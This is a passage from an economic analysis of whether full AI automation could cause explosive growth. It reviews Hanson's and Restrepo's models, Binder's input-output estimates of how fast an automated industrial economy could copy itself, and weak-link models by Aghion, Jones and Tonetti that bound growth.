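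This penalty is mild because, in the Cobb-Douglas form, a fixed supply of human services never blocks growth elsewhere. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) separates full from partial automation more sharply. If machines can do all tasks, long-run growth is proportional to the growth of computing power and robots. If some cognitive work still needs people, that work becomes a bottleneck, and long-run growth again depends on technology that makes people more productive. The difference comes from how essential the human jobs are. An economy can manage without more waiters more easily than without more of something every factory needs.

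In Hanson's simplest model, the takeover is also sudden, because AI workers become worth building for every job at the same time. A second version has a continuum of jobs, ranked by people's advantage over computers. Computers do the jobs below some cut-off and people do the rest. As hardware gets cheaper, the cut-off moves up.

Jobs complement each other, so cheap computers raise wages at first by making people more valuable in the jobs they still do. Competition from computers outweighs this effect only once computers do most jobs. This fits the historical record, in which machines have mostly raised wages, but it also means that the record is weak evidence about what happens later.

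The middle of the transition can be quick. Hanson supposes that the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th. Computers must overcome this factor of three to go from a quarter of jobs to three quarters. They must overcome a second factor of three because people crowd into a third as many jobs and so earn less relative to output per head. If hardware prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, this ninefold shift takes about four years.

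The 22% is an assumed growth rate for the middle of the transition, between the old rate and the new one. If growth started at 10%, as in the calculation with a 20% saving rate, the shift would take closer to five years. So the speed at which machines take over jobs depends mainly on hardware prices, and how much people save affects it less than it affects the growth rate.

### Growth at the pace of computing power

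Economists have recently returned to models in which an exogenous trend in computing drives growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) sets out a much more general model than Hanson's, without assuming a Cobb-Douglas production function. Output depends on many kinds of work. People can do each kind, or computers can do it using a certain amount of computing power. The production function has constant returns to scale.

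The model assumes that AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the total amount of computing power, Q, grows without limit along a path set outside the model. For physical work, Q also includes the energy and machinery that computers need.

Restrepo divides work into two classes. If output keeps growing, bottleneck work must either expand or become infinitely valuable. This class probably includes producing energy and delivering goods. Supplementary work, which may include crafts or hospitality, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy expands. He proves that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, and some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

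The growth result is easiest to follow when all work is bottleneck work. Computers then take part in everything, so a person who does a task that would need 100 units of computing power frees those 100 units for use elsewhere. Human labour becomes equivalent to a fixed amount of extra computing power. With constant returns, output is proportional to the total:

Y = A · (Q + computing power equivalent to human labour)

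Here A is the output that one more unit of computing power yields. The human part is fixed and Q keeps growing, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as computing power, even without other technical progress. The human share of income shrinks towards zero, and wages cannot rise above the value of the computing power that would replace the worker.

Wages level off in Restrepo's model but fall in Hanson's. In Restrepo's model, everything that production needs expands with computing power, so each added unit of computing power is as productive as the last. In Hanson's, AI workers share equipment that grows slowly, so each new worker adds less output. This is also why machine labour has to grow at 80% a year in Hanson's model for output to grow at 45%, while in Restrepo's the two grow at the same rate.

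Restrepo proves that output grows at the same rate as computing power, whether that is 3% or 30% a year, but he does not prove that the rate is high. He notes that the world's computing capacity rose from about 10^15 operations per second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007, and puts peak capacity now at about 10^21. These figures imply growth of roughly 26% a year from 1980 to 2007 and about 40% a year since. If computing power kept growing at these rates after AI could do all work, his result would imply explosive or nearly explosive economic growth.

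But computing power grew this fast while it was a small part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information processing equipment at less than 2% of American output. A small industry can grow much faster than the economy by taking a larger share of investment, but it cannot keep doing this once it makes up most of the economy.

To see what would replace the outside path, suppose people invest a share s of output in computing power, which costs P per unit. Once human labour is negligible,

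growth rate of Q = s · A / P − depreciation

This is the earlier formula for constant returns, with the price P shown explicitly. If P is constant, growth is steady, and if P keeps falling, growth accelerates without limit. A constant growth rate for computing power is therefore an odd benchmark when returns are constant and prices are falling. It could be too high at first and too low later.

In *Discussion*, a formal comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object to both the constant returns and the outside path. Scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals might limit growth even if computers could do all the work. They argue that Restrepo's result would hold only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as labour.

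Trammell and Korinek are less worried about rare earths in particular, because these metals occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust and an economy with enough energy could keep extracting them. This is a better answer to the rare-earth example than to the general objection, since Restrepo's theorem requires every essential input to expand along with computing power. If a scarce input grew more slowly, decreasing returns would come back, and 30% growth in computing power would yield less than 30% growth in output.

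The discussants also point out that Restrepo's function combines production with people's preferences. Even if factories have constant returns, consumers change what they buy as they get richer, and some of their wants can be satisfied completely. Doubling every kind of work therefore may not double the value people get from it. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a similar objection about more consumption per person. Both objections seem to bear more on how long fast growth lasts than on whether it starts.

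Thompson and colleagues have a deeper objection to the outside path. They argue that past growth in computing power came largely from chips getting cheaper for the same performance, and that this progress has slowed. Without better chips or algorithms, more computing power would need proportionally more spending. If AI also remains much more expensive than people for many tasks, firms may not invest enough to automate them, and the economy could settle at a limited amount of computing power.

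In the model, that would happen if the return on computing power fell too low to fund further growth before machines had taken over the bottlenecks. Restrepo's second premise rules this out. His theorem is still useful because it identifies the growth of computing power as the quantity to explain, but it can't show whether an economy would produce that growth.

Hanson's model faces a similar difficulty because it takes the fall in hardware prices as given. Chips have become cheaper because people do research on them, and Trammell and Korinek note that the semiconductor research workforce has grown along with chip efficiency, though only about a fifth as fast. Hanson's model shows that growth can be explosive even if the economy's growth doesn't feed back into research, but not that hardware can keep getting cheaper without a growing research effort. Someone who doubts the research loop because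 ideas get harder to find might reasonably doubt the price trend for the same reason.

### What cheaper machines have done so far

The idea that cheaper capital goods drive growth has a long history outside work on AI. Economists use the term investment-specific technological change for progress that makes machines better or cheaper. People benefit from it only if they invest, since an old machine does not improve when a new one becomes cheaper. Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, estimated that such progress accounts for most of American growth after the Second World War.

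Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, explain the calculation. They divide capital into equipment, with an exponent of 0.17, and structures such as factories and offices, with an exponent of 0.13. Labour has the remaining 0.70. The price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by about 4% a year over the postwar period, while other technology improved by 0.38% a year. Steady growth in output, apart from growth in the workforce, is then

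(0.0038 + 0.17 × 0.04) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.13) = 1.5% a year

Greenwood and Jovanovic attribute 63% of this growth to cheaper equipment. The formula has the same form as Hanson's, with equipment in place of hardware. So economists already use the mechanism in Hanson's model to explain ordinary growth.

In the American figures, however, cheaper equipment adds only about one percentage point a year to growth, while cheaper hardware adds 41 points in Hanson's economy after the takeover. Most of the gap comes from the price trend, which is nearly nine times as fast in Hanson's model. The exponent it acts on is also 1.6 times as large, and the multiplier for reproducible inputs is three times as large. The historical record supports the direction of the effect, but it has no example of an input that has a quarter of the weight in production and halves in price every two years.

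American productivity growth slowed after about 1973, although equipment kept getting cheaper. Greenwood and Jovanovic find that accounting for better equipment makes the slowdown look even larger, because firms had more effective capital than the usual statistics show and still produced little more with it. They attribute the slowdown to the years firms take to adopt new technology and learn to use it. If they're right, the effect of cheap hardware could be delayed but no smaller in the end.

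Another complication is that machines need buildings, which have become more expensive. Choi and Lee (2026), in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, estimate that cheaper equipment has added 1.32 percentage points a year to American growth since 1970, while more expensive structures have subtracted 0.50. Their model includes some effects on research, but most of the 0.50 comes from production, where firms build less because structures cost more.

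Hanson holds the price of ordinary capital constant. If it rose by 1% a year relative to other goods, steady growth in his example would be about two percentage points lower, because ordinary capital has the largest exponent in the model. The reduction is small compared with 45% growth, but it matters more if hardware prices fall slowly. Choi and Lee attribute about half of the rise in construction prices since 1996 to falling productivity in construction. AI workers who could build might reverse that trend, which would make data centres and power plants cheaper, as well as chips.

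## The case from industrial data: how fast an automated economy could copy itself

Once AI workers are cheap, ordinary capital such as factories, machine tools and power stations can become the main limit on growth. Governments collect detailed statistics on what it takes to make these things, so one can estimate how fast an automated economy could copy itself without first guessing how easily labour replaces capital.

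The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who published it in German in 1937 and in English in 1945. In his model, each production process turns some goods into others in fixed proportions and can run at any scale. Whatever people produce beyond the necessities of life goes back into production. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a fastest rate of steady growth, which economists now call the von Neumann growth rate. He had to assume that labour could expand without limit, as AI workers could.

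### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and materials. To make $100 of machines a year, machine makers use up $40 of materials and need $100 of machines in their workshops. To make $100 of materials a year, materials producers use up $20 of materials and need $200 of machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make $100 of machines, this economy needs $50 of materials, of which $40 goes to the machine makers and $10 back to the materials producers. The two industries together use $200 of machines. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 add to the stock. So the stock grows at 80/200, or 0.40 a year, and the economy doubles about every 21 months.

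The growth rate depends on the mix of industries. If the economy made $100 of materials for every $100 of machines, $40 of the materials would go to waste, and the industries would use $300 of machines. Only $70 of new machines would be left after replacing worn-out ones, so the growth rate would be 0.23.

With hundreds of industries, the same calculation takes the form

x = U·x + W·x + g·B·x

where x is the list of yearly outputs. The table U records the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, W the goods it needs to replace worn-out capital, and B the capital it ties up. On the right are the three uses of output when nobody consumes anything: supplies, replacement and new capital. A standard theorem about tables of this kind guarantees that only one growth rate, g, goes with positive output in every industry, and that no other mix can sustain faster growth.

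### Four hundred American industries

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He took U from the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record purchases among about 400 industries. An entry might give how many cents' worth of electricity it takes to make a dollar's worth of aluminium.

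The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points, as Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter article on the same work. This is good evidence that production methods change slowly enough for the tables to be useful over five years, but weaker evidence about an economy with a completely different mix of industries.

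Binder bases capital and wear on official estimates of each industry's equipment and buildings, and adds public roads, water systems and power utilities. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%. He holds production methods constant except that machines do the work of people, so a tonne of steel takes the same ore, electricity and equipment as in 2017.

If that labour were free and the economy reinvested everything, it could grow at 0.61 a year, doubling every 1.1 years. This assumes that plants run as much as they do now. If they ran at full capacity during their present shifts, the rate would be 0.77. It would be 0.85 in what the official survey calls an emergency, with plants running day and night but stopping for maintenance, and 1.38 with no stops at all. Binder expects robot factories to fall between the last two. Longer hours raise the growth rate because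 each machine produces more, so each unit of output requires less capital.

These rates are surprisingly high for an economy with fixed methods. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, a dollar of American capital produces 29 cents of output a year. If neither the methods nor the mix of products could change, the economy could grow by at most 29% a year before subtracting depreciation, even if people consumed nothing.

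Binder's rate is higher mainly because his economy makes different things. Housing is a large part of American capital, but it doesn't help to build factories, so the fastest-growing economy doesn't expand it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction rises from 4.7% of output today to 19.5% in that economy, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Shifting output towards industries that need little capital has much of the effect that substitution between labour and capital has in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

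### Why robots and chips hardly change the result

Automated labour costs money, so Binder adds two industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. He prices a humanoid body at $30,000. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but manufacturers build them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering, and their parts resemble a car's. Binder notes that the manufacturer Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly targeting $20,000 for a full-sized one.

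If human labour costs $30 an hour, a robot that works nearly every hour of the year does about $260,000 of work and pays for itself in six weeks. If it worked only 2,000 hours a year, like a full-time worker, it would take six months to pay for itself.

Because the robot works around the clock, it replaces about four full-time workers, and its body costs about $7,500 per worker replaced. At Binder's central estimate, data-centre capital adds about $3,300. So an AI worker that does physical work costs roughly $11,000, which is less than the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu assume for one without a body.

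At current plant use, these costs reduce the fastest growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, it falls to 0.33. The two-industry example shows why the first reduction is so small. Suppose robots and computers add 5% to the machines that each industry needs. The industries then tie up $210 instead of $200, and growth falls from 0.40 to 0.38. If they cost ten times as much, the industries tie up $300, and growth falls to 0.23. Robots and computers, which supply the labour, are such a small part of the cost of expansion that their price has little effect on growth until it rises a great deal. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%.

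So the price of AI workers matters far less here than in Erdil and Besiroglu's model or Hanson's. If methods stayed fixed, even free AI workers would add only about five percentage points to growth, because the economy would still need just as many factories and power stations.

Much more expensive AI workers would still be a problem, and they could cost more than ten times the central estimate, because estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. On 9 May 2026, Binder revised how he modeled the robot and computing industries to make them more realistic, which lowered his growth rates moderately.

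### Mines, delays and consumption

*The AI Industrial Explosion* then adds further costs one at a time. Each row of the table includes those above it.

| Cost added | Current plant use | Full capacity in present shifts | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
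| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

After all these costs, growth reaches the explosive threshold of 30% a year (a continuous rate of 0.26) in every column except the first, where it is 26% a year.

As an economy grows, it has to mine poorer ores. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much mining capital in an economy twice as large, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. Iron, which matters more for machinery, would take at most 1.4 times as much even in the economy ten times as large. Poorer ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because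 mining is a small industry.

Oil is a more serious problem. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and quadrupling the capital stock would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. So the economy would probably have to switch to electricity from other sources.

That requires a lot of capital. With plants running at emergency levels and the costs Binder expects in 2030, an economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage could grow at 0.45 a year, and one powered by nuclear plants at 0.50. With fossil fuels at today's extraction costs, the rate is 0.79. The solar figure is too high because four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, as one reader objected and Binder agreed.

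The doubled mining cost in the table therefore seems too small an allowance for replacing fossil fuels. Binder doesn't carry the electrified cases through the remaining rows, but extending his arithmetic suggests that, with his delays, solar would allow growth of about 0.40 and nuclear about 0.44. With his allowance for consumption, those rates fall to 0.20 and 0.23. The lower rates equal 22–25% a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive. Running plants for more hours or building cheaper power systems could raise growth to explosive rates.

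A factory that takes a year to build ties up materials before it produces anything. This delay slows a fast-growing economy because the materials have to come from the output of an earlier and much smaller economy. In the two-industry example, an average delay of half a year in putting new machines to use lowers growth from 0.40 to 0.34.

Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders use materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and a six-month delay implies a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the average delay for structures were two years, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 before accounting for mining and consumption.

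**Consumption.** The last row fits a standard formula from the theory of saving:

growth rate = (fastest growth rate − 0.10) / 1.5

The 0.10 is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and the 1.5 measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. These numbers reproduce all four entries in the last row. At emergency use, they imply that people reinvest about 54% of output after replacing worn-out capital.

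That is much more than people invest now. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If people reinvested only a fifth of output after wear, growth at emergency use would be about 0.12. Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation gives 0.30 with 20% saving, but their model gives 0.11 if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5. So Binder's industrial data seem to fit the lower elasticity better. To grow by 30% a year, his economy would have to reinvest about 44% of output after wear.

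Binder thinks reinvesting half would be a conservative assumption, because countries and companies that reinvest less would fall behind. If two countries start out equal and can grow at 0.80 a year, one that reinvests everything will produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half. Rivals would therefore have a strong incentive to reinvest, but we can't infer from this what a world at peace would choose.

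### Physical output and GDP

Binder measures physical output instead of GDP. GDP depends on prices, which would no longer resemble today's if machines made everything, including more machines, because goods would become extremely cheap. He also thinks physical output is the better guide to military power and material abundance.

On a balanced growth path, this makes no difference. If the output of every good grows by 40%, so does GDP, whatever the prices. But the two can differ while the economy's mix of industries is changing. If machinery output grows a hundredfold while schools and restaurants barely expand, GDP growth depends on machinery's weight in GDP, which falls as machinery becomes cheaper.

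They can also diverge later if people want services that only other people can provide. Binder estimates that in an economy that reinvests half its output, the goods and services available for consumption would double every 20 months, as would the machines. This result is stronger than one about machines alone, but it assumes that people keep wanting more of what industry can make.

### Getting there from today's economy

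An economy can grow at its fastest rate only with the right mix of industries, and America's current mix is very different. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore calculates how quickly the mix could change.

It starts with a simple case, in which investors divert a share of national output into an automated sector that also reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13%, which is about what the United States now invests in physical capital, the economy doubles in about five years. If the share is only 0.1%, doubling takes about seven years longer, or twelve years in total, because the automated sector grows exponentially. So an industrial explosion would not need the whole country's support, although the automated sector's owners would have to keep reinvesting its output for years.

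The main calculation divides the economy into 71 industries and finds the fastest growth path from the present mix of industries, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals output can double within months because America makes little of either now. Power generation grows much more slowly because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Nothing can be made without energy, so Binder takes the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

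At current plant use, utilities take 4.3 years to double, 1.9 years to double again and 1.5 years to double a third time. At emergency use, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. These times assume that new capital is ready at once and that consumption stays at its current level, which by the fourth year means saving nearly 90% of output. With a saving rate of 50% and a half-year delay before new capital is ready, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

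Those last figures suggest that explosive growth might not start until several years after full automation, even if the economy's fastest growth rate is high enough to count as explosive. Energy output would grow by an average of about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. With 30% saving and a one-year delay, Binder finds that the first doubling would take nearly seven years, an average of about 10% a year.

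Breaking up existing capital to build new factories would gain at most a few months, because most of it already produces things that people need and much of the rest is housing. Raising the saving rate above about 70% doesn't help either, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

This calculation leaves out the time it would take investors to respond and builders to learn new techniques. But it also starts from today's economy, and by the time AI can do all the work, firms may already have built many more data centres, robot factories and power plants.

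### Robot production

In the transition at emergency plant use, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. To check whether this is realistic, Binder cites Epoch AI's analysis of the supply chains for robot parts. Epoch AI found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5–15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged, and estimated doubling times of 10 to 16 months for more mature kinds of robot. That would be fast enough for the early years of Binder's transition. Later, robot production would have to grow along with the rest of the economy, and we can't infer much about that from today's supply chains.

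The actual number of robots has grown much more slowly. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's robots most recently took six years to double in number. Growth has been this slow because robots can do few jobs at present, so it probably doesn't show how fast manufacturers could build them if robots could do every job. Still, production would have to speed up a lot before the number of robots doubled every year.

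Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, which is close to Binder's result. They are less confident than usual in their note's methods and conclusions, so their estimate adds only modest support to Binder's.

Davidson and Hadshar also describe an earlier stage that Binder's transition leaves out, in which AI could direct human workers before there are many robots. They suggest that more productive workers could double physical output, better-run organisations could triple it, and a larger manual workforce could double it again. They put the combined gain at about tenfold within a few years.

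If that is right, explosive growth could begin before full automation, and the economy would have much more output to invest in robots. But a threefold gain from better management alone seems hard to reconcile with the importance of capital in Binder's tables, since even a well-run steel mill needs furnaces and electricity. Each of these gains can also happen only once, so they could shorten the transition but would not sustain explosive growth after it.

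### Letting production methods change

Assuming that production methods stay fixed probably makes the estimate of the fastest growth rate too low. Firms chose their present methods when labour was expensive, and they would choose others if it were nearly free. In the third part of the series, Binder lets methods change but still allows no new inventions.

The change he is most confident about is to remove what exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. After allowing for delays, this raises the fastest growth rate at emergency plant use from about 0.68 to 0.88 a year. (The starting point is slightly different from the table's because he estimates delays separately for each industry and leaves out the extra cost of mining.)

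He then adds better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and a shift from capital towards labour. Together these raise the rate to about 1.28. Short-lived equipment makes sense because, if the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years will be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all its life.

Old production methods can also raise the growth rate. Binder finds that the fastest growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also required more capital per unit of output. Cheap AI workers would make the older methods attractive again. When Binder lets each of 97 comparable industries use the best methods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and also applies most of the earlier changes, the fastest rate reaches about 1.7 to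 1.8.

Binder's central estimate for existing or past methods is between 1 and 2 a year, before consumption. He has not worked out how the new methods would affect the use of natural resources. The result about old methods is probably more useful for its direction than its size, since a 1947 product can differ greatly from a modern one with the same name.

Energy limits how much these changes can help. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it uses indirectly. This takes about a month for machine tools but 1.6 years for solar electricity, so an economy that runs on present solar technology cannot grow faster than about 0.64 a year, however efficient its other industries are. Binder also calculates growth without the capital that serves human workers. Before accounting for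 delays, the maximum growth rate is then 1.15 a year with today's energy sources but 0.48 with solar electricity.

Better technology could loosen this limit. Binder describes a solar power system with panels built to last one year instead of 25. In about ten days, it could produce as much energy as was needed to build it. The system and the factories that make it could double in between ten days and a month. That design uses solar cells that manufacturers don't yet make at scale and assumes decades of engineering progress. An exogenous-growth model can include such progress, but the case for explosive growth then depends on future technology as well as current production methods.

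### How far to trust the tables

Relative prices would change enormously, but this matters less than it might seem because the growth rate depends on physical quantities, which the tables just count in dollars. If the price of materials doubled in the two-industry example, every entry that involves materials would change, but the growth rate would still be 0.40.

The main weakness is that the data average over the different products within each industry. The tables treat a dollar of electronics as the same product whether it buys a telephone or a machine for making advanced chips. The data on capital are coarser than those on goods used up in production, covering only about 70 industries, so Binder gives each narrower industry the capital intensity of the group it belongs to. If the plants that matter most for growth need unusually large amounts of capital, the estimated maximum growth rate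 will be too high.

One reader thought advanced chips could be such a bottleneck, because their supply chain is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build extra capacity early. He acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that a larger industry might contain a hidden bottleneck. I think his reply works better for the long run than for the transition, when money may not be enough to buy equipment that only a few suppliers know how to make.

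Imports raise a similar problem because the calculation assumes that the United States makes everything itself, though it now buys many of its machines and components abroad. The world as a whole has no imports, so a global estimate depends on whether American data also describe production elsewhere.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation with free labour for 18 rich countries, using broader industry groups. The average rate is 0.54 a year without Britain and Ireland, whose data look unreliable, and the American rate is also 0.54. Rates in the remaining countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. So the result is not peculiar to the United States, but the comparison leaves out China and India. Binder told a reader he would expect somewhat faster growth with Chinese methods, because they use more labour, but he could not find reliable data.

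Binder also assumes that AI can do every industrial task. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, since displaced workers could move into the remaining jobs.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems fair. A von Neumann growth rate is a maximum, and whether an economy comes close to it depends on how much people reinvest and whether governments allow it. But many economists doubt that explosive growth is possible without new ideas, and Binder's figures are a serious answer to them.

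That answer still depends on constant returns to reproducible inputs. Input-output tables show what industries use at their present size, and Binder assumes that an economy a hundred times larger would need a hundred times as much of everything. He relaxes this for mining and fuel, but no industry in the calculation runs short of land, water or places to put its waste heat. We can use the tables to estimate how fast an economy with constant returns would grow, but they contain no evidence that returns would stay constant as the economy grew.

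## The case that growth stays bounded

The calculations so far assume that machines can do all the work. If production still needs even a few tasks that only people can do, output has a ceiling, however cheap and numerous the machines become.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links, because strengthening the other links in a chain does little to strengthen it. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but Jones points out that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

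The main historical evidence comes from computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of an article by Jones, notes that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it did through the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine. This fits the weak-links idea well. But none of those technologies could do every task, so the record is weak evidence about a technology that can do them all.

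### The ceiling on output

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build weak links into a production function. Output depends on a large number of tasks, and X is the amount of each one:

Y = A · (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below one. With ρ = −1, for example, σ is 0.5.

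Machines can do a fraction β of the tasks, and people do the rest. One machine or one worker produces one unit of a task. If K machines and L workers spread evenly over their tasks, each automated task gets K/β machines and each human task gets L/(1−β) workers. Output is then

Y = A · [β^(1−ρ) · K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Now let the number of machines grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, K^ρ shrinks to zero and the first term disappears, which leaves

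ceiling on Y = A · L · (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

If people keep 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what people could produce without machines. One factor of ten arises because all the workers work on a tenth of the tasks, and the other because only those tasks are still scarce. If σ is zero, only the first factor remains. That case gives Binder's estimate that production could grow twentyfold if people still had to do one task in twenty.

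If β stays constant, growth in output per person eventually slows to the growth rate of A. Aghion and colleagues connect this to Baumol's cost disease. When an industry's productivity rises quickly, as in farming, its products become cheaper and take a shrinking share of spending, so slow-growing industries come to account for most of it. Growth then depends, in their words, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

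But β can keep rising without reaching one. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy can grow steadily even with A constant. In the formula, the ceiling then grows at a yearly rate equal to that fraction divided by 1−σ. Growth of 0.30 would require machines to take over 15% of the remaining tasks every year if σ is 0.5, or 21% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines have taken over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year in American private business since 1950. So explosive growth doesn't require full automation, but without it, machines would have to take over tasks about ten times as fast as in the past, and the stock of machines would have to keep up.

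### How large the one-off gain could be

An economy can also grow explosively before it reaches a ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with 10% of tasks left to people and ρ = −1, automation would still multiply output by a hundred. Growth would average about 0.31 a year if that increase took 15 years, and about 0.09 if it took 50.

The calculation assumes almost unlimited machine input. In Aghion and colleagues' function, it takes 81 machines per human worker to reach half the ceiling and 729 to reach 90% of it. Providing 729 for each of the 180 million American workers in the earlier calculations would take 131 billion machines. At $15,000 apiece, and with no other equipment, they would cost about $2,000 trillion, or a century of present American output. An economy fifty times as large would produce that much in two years, which makes the total less forbidding.

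The gain also depends heavily on what the 10% refers to. The hundredfold figure is measured from an economy in which people do everything, but Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do 81% of the tasks in American private business. If people kept a tenth of the work they do now, output could still rise at least a hundredfold. But if they kept a tenth of all tasks, machines would take over only about half of present human work, and with the same elasticity output would rise about sixfold, or only six years of growth at 0.30.

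Jones and Tonetti get much smaller gains from the same kind of production function. They work with the share of spending on a group of tasks, which is easier to observe than the number of tasks. If machines could do those tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−share))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Unlimited cognitive work would add only about 18%, if such work makes up half of all labour and a third of output. In Jones's later article, as Conversable Economist reports, cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and the gain is 19%. The gains are similar because the later article combines a larger share with a lower elasticity.

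These gains are small partly because the formula holds the amount of every other task constant, as if machines replaced every office worker and those workers then did nothing. If they instead moved into the remaining human jobs and were just as productive there, output in the version with an 18% gain would rise by about 48%. If the machines used in other tasks also doubled in number, output would be about 2.4 times its original level. Many office workers would be less productive in their new jobs, at least at first, so the truth probably lies between assuming they do nothing and assuming they are just as productive.

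The table applies both assumptions to an economy where people at first do all tasks, then keep 10% of them while unlimited machines do the other 90%.

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if displaced workers stay idle (start = 1) | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The hundredfold gain and the very modest ones come from different assumptions about the elasticity, the amount of automation and what displaced workers do, not from rival theories. Even with an elasticity of 0.2, an eighteenfold gain would be enough for almost ten years of growth at 0.30 a year, if it came that quickly.

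### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti go beyond these static calculations by projecting growth from the history of automation. In their model, either capital or labour can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so firms gradually automate more tasks. The main benefit comes after firms automate a task, because its productivity then rises at the rate machines improve.

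Measuring how much faster machines improve than people starts with the growth of labour-augmenting productivity, which has the same effect on output as adding workers. In American private business, it grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. Automation raises it by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. At an automation rate of 1.7% a year and an elasticity of 0.3, this effect adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points a year. That leaves about −0.1 points a year for people's own improvement at their tasks and all other sources of productivity combined.

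Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so better machines must explain the rest. Since capital earned about 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that total factor productivity would have grown 87% less since 1950 if automation had stopped then, with machines still improving but doing only the tasks they already did.

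Jones and Tonetti then use these estimates in a model where research produces better machines and automation speeds up research. Growth in their projections is slow even with this feedback loop included. In the January 2026 draft, they projected that if automation continued as in the past, output per person would be 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In the March draft, they lowered the 2060 figure to 13% and projected that growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. Jones's slides from May give a 2060 figure of 15%.

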